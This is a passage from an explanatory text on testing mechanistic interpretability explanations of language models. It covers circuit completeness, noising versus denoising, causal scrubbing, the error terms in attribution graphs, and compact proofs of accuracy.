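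The completeness test extends this comparison to other subsets. Let F be the average lead, M the model, C the circuit and K any subset of the circuit's heads. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every K. If K is empty, this is just the test of faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, the score shows how well the model manages without it.

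The test detects interactions. F(M) − F(C) is what the heads outside the circuit add when K is present, and F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) is what they add when K is absent. The difference between the two is the interaction between K and the outside heads. A perfectly faithful circuit can therefore fail the test only if some of its heads interact with heads outside it.

Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The scores were small for ten random subsets and for each group of heads with the same function, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the score as large as possible. The worst of these subsets scored 3.09, compared with 0.46 when nothing was removed, so its heads must interact with the rest of the network by at least 2.6 logits. Most of these subsets mixed heads with different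 functions, and the team did not explain why they mattered.

The team also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct name. Its average lead was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. The averages may have been so close because some of the missing heads raise the lead and others lower it. Errors on different prompts can also cancel in the average.

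The test covers only the parts that an experimenter removes. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place in both the circuit and the model, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Their test therefore could not show whether the explanation leaves out something important that the MLPs do.

They also used the circuit to predict a new failure. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause more errors. On sentences that did this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. An extra mention of the name that already occurred twice caused no such problem. However, when both names were repeated, some heads behaved in ways the explanation did not cover.

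### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The direction of a test affects which parts it finds. In noising, researchers run the network on a normal prompt but replace one part's output with its output from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. Denoising does the reverse, restoring one part's normal output during a run on the corrupted prompt.

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, because corrupting either one changes the result, but it finds neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a transformer can contain AND-like arrangements, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like arrangements, where heads back each other up. Most searches for circuits have used noising, so they tend to miss backups.

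Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested this on a tiny transformer. Two heads each send 1 to a unit that computes 1 − relu(1 − x), where x is the total it receives. The output is 1 if at least one head is active, as in an OR gate. They tried three common ways of searching for a circuit, all with noising:

- A greedy search removes connections one at a time and restores those that turn out to matter. It kept only one of the heads, and the order of the search determined which.
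- A search that learns which connections to keep also kept only one, which depended on its starting values.
- A search that estimates each connection's effect from derivatives kept neither, because the output does not change when x falls slightly below 2.

With denoising, all three searches found both heads, but they had the corresponding trouble with an AND gate.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection, or edge, AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading to the same part. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR edge changed it little. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one, as expected if their contributions add.

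In indirect object identification, the AND edges into a part usually came from heads with different functions. For example, some heads that help detect the repeated name needed input both from heads that find its earlier occurrence and from heads that record which word came before. The OR edges into a part almost always came from heads with the same function. ADDER gates affected the output more than AND or OR gates, so additive contributions seem to account for much of this behaviour.

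Searching in both directions also produced better circuits. The team compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model more than removing one found with noising alone, so fewer backups had remained outside it. The circuits also varied less between runs. For name identification with 1,000 edges, circuits from repeated runs of the learned search differed by about 90 fewer edges on average when the search used both directions. For two of the three search methods, circuits found with both directions were about as faithful as those found with noising alone, so testing only faithfulness would not have shown the improvement.

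Chen and colleagues measured completeness only by removing the whole circuit, which is the case of Wang and colleagues' test where the removed subset K is the entire circuit C. A circuit that contains just one input of an AND gate can pass this test, because removing that input disables the gate. A circuit that contains just one input of an OR gate can pass the faithfulness test. An experimenter therefore needs both tests, and preferably also tests that remove only part of the circuit.

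The three labels also don't cover every interaction. In an exclusive-or gate, corrupting one input of a clean run changes the output, and so does restoring one input of a corrupted run. Both searches would therefore find both edges, and the method would label them ADDER even though they interact strongly. Removing both edges would reveal the mistake, because the output would return to its original value. The number of gates of each kind also depends on the search. The greedy search found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while the other two searches found far fewer OR edges.

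### Exchanging activations that should be equivalent

Completeness concerns which parts belong in a circuit, not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a way to test the description as well.

Suppose a model reads three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two exceeds 3. Researchers think that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a later part combines the results. If they are right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. An activation that they think doesn't matter can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, making every exchange that the hypothesis permits, with new inputs chosen at random. If the hypothesis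 is right, the model should perform as well as before.

This is a form of Wimsatt's intersubstitution test, in which one may exchange parts only for others of the same class. The experimenter exchanges a part's activations instead of the part itself, and the hypothesis defines the classes. The wiring stays the same, so a good score does not show that the behaviour is aggregative. But the activations of A and B now come from different inputs, which breaks any relationship between them that the hypothesis leaves out. If the model's performance depends on that relationship, it falls.

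A vague explanation can score well because it permits few swaps of activations between inputs. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. On their scale, 100 per cent means the model performs as well as before, and 0 per cent means it performs as it does when the correct answers are shuffled. A general account of three attention heads scored 88 per cent with details about two of them added, 84 per cent with details about the third, and 72 per cent with all the details. The test of the most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

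The team also tested the usual account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Once a model has read "Aunt Sally", for instance, they help it predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. The usual account describes a real mechanism but leaves out much of how it works. It recovered only 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction is likely to help. The score rose to 86 per cent after the team let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added routes for information from the first layer, and treated three heads in that layer separately.

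A false hypothesis can still pass. Suppose two parts each add the same random error to the output, either +1 or −1. Their combined error is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If scrubbing takes their activations from inputs unrelated to each other, the errors sometimes cancel and the variance falls to 2. This may improve the model's performance, which can hide damage from other replacements. Scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

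Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method at Redwood Research, later said its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. Shlegeris thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and advised judging methods by how well they perform practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks that do modular addition had held up quite well.

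### What replacement models leave out

Attribution graphs trace one answer through learned features that stand in for a model's MLPs. The graphs' reliability depends on how much of the computation the features miss. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic measured this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The normalized error in reproducing MLP outputs was about 11.5 per cent for the research model with 10 million features and 21.7 per cent for Haiku with 30 million.

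If the features replace the MLPs in every layer, an error in one layer changes the input to the next. This full replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure does not include the easiest predictions.

The graphs use a local replacement model instead. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds back what the features did not reproduce. With attention and normalization also frozen, it matches the original output exactly on the chosen prompt. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the explanation is right. The amounts added back appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace the computation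 back through them.

Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for how much the errors matter. A graph's completeness score, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test, is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score counts only influence traceable all the way from the prompt to the output. In one example, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, about 64 per cent of the influence along a two-step path is traceable, but only 41 per cent along a four-step path.

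That example used features that can write to many later layers. With features that each write to a single layer, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Single-layer features also need longer chains. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with single-layer features and 2.3 with multi-layer features.

The errors can also hide the most important part of a computation. Haiku refused a malware request in which the team had scrambled the spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

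To test the graphs' predictions, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. This suggests that the graphs are fairly good at identifying large effects. But the comparison left out whether each effect was positive or negative, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were right.

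In a broader test, the team made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The normalized squared error between them was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the response.

When the team suppressed Haiku's features for a final digit of 6 in "36+59", the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6+6=12, but the model answered 91.

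Some of the successful interventions were also easy tests. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights, so only the indirect effects provide a real test. In the case studies, the team usually reversed features instead of removing them, and intervened over whichever layers produced the largest effect. These experiments are therefore better evidence for the main routes in a graph than for the exact sizes of the effects. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which they describe on the website Neuronpedia.

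### Compact proofs and compounding errors

Each of these tests samples only some of the possible removals or exchanges. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The proof can be shorter where the explanation covers a part's behaviour. Elsewhere, it must assume that the unexplained part reduces accuracy as much as possible. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof, but it cannot make the bound false.

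"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The table shows what can be proved about the models' accuracy with different amounts of this explanation.

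| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Separate attention from copying | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention calculation further | 31.6% | 2 million |

Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, so one has to judge an explanation by both the strength of the guarantee and the length of the proof. For proofs of the same length, models that the explanation fitted better had stronger guarantees.

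Part of the loss comes from ignoring how parts vary together. If two parts depend on the same number, their worst cases may not be able to occur together, so adding them may give a total that can't be reached, as in Refaeli and colleagues' example of two terms with a shared input. The proof with a guarantee of 70.2 per cent includes a correction for this, without which the guarantee falls to 34.9 per cent.

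Small unexplained remainders cause a larger problem. The model calculates its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. The strongest pattern in the product, the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

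Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. If the correct answer leads by 3, the model will almost always be right, but we can't prove this without showing that the signs rarely match. If the worst-case estimate overstates the error tenfold at each of three successive stages, the final limit on the error is 1,000 times too large.

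A weak guarantee therefore shows only that the explanation doesn't rule out the remainders combining badly, not that they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and argues that the method can evaluate any mechanistic explanation because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. For large language models, compounding errors remain a serious obstacle.

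### An order for the tests

A researcher with an explanation to check could proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down the behaviour, the score, the baseline and what each part is supposed to do. Set aside some prompts that played no role in finding the explanation.
2. Run the proposed parts alone on the new prompts, and compare the results prompt by prompt.
3. Remove the proposed parts from the network and see whether the behaviour survives.
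4. Remove the same subsets from the circuit and the network. Try random subsets and groups with the same function, then search for the subset that does most to separate the two.
5. Repeat the search for important parts in the other direction, and add any that only one direction finds.
6. Exchange activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. Make the explanation more specific step by step, and note where the score falls.
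7. Predict the sign and size of some new interventions, including effects several layers later, and then carry them out.
8. If the network is small enough, try to prove a guarantee.

A good result is suspect if it depends on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 in which a circuit found on prompts with two names had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three names. A circuit that changes from one run of the search to the next is also suspect, since the search may be choosing arbitrarily among backup components.

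A circuit can also pass these tests because it is too large. In the extreme case, the circuit is the whole network, which passes every test of faithfulness and completeness but explains nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six published circuits and found that removing 20 per cent of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.
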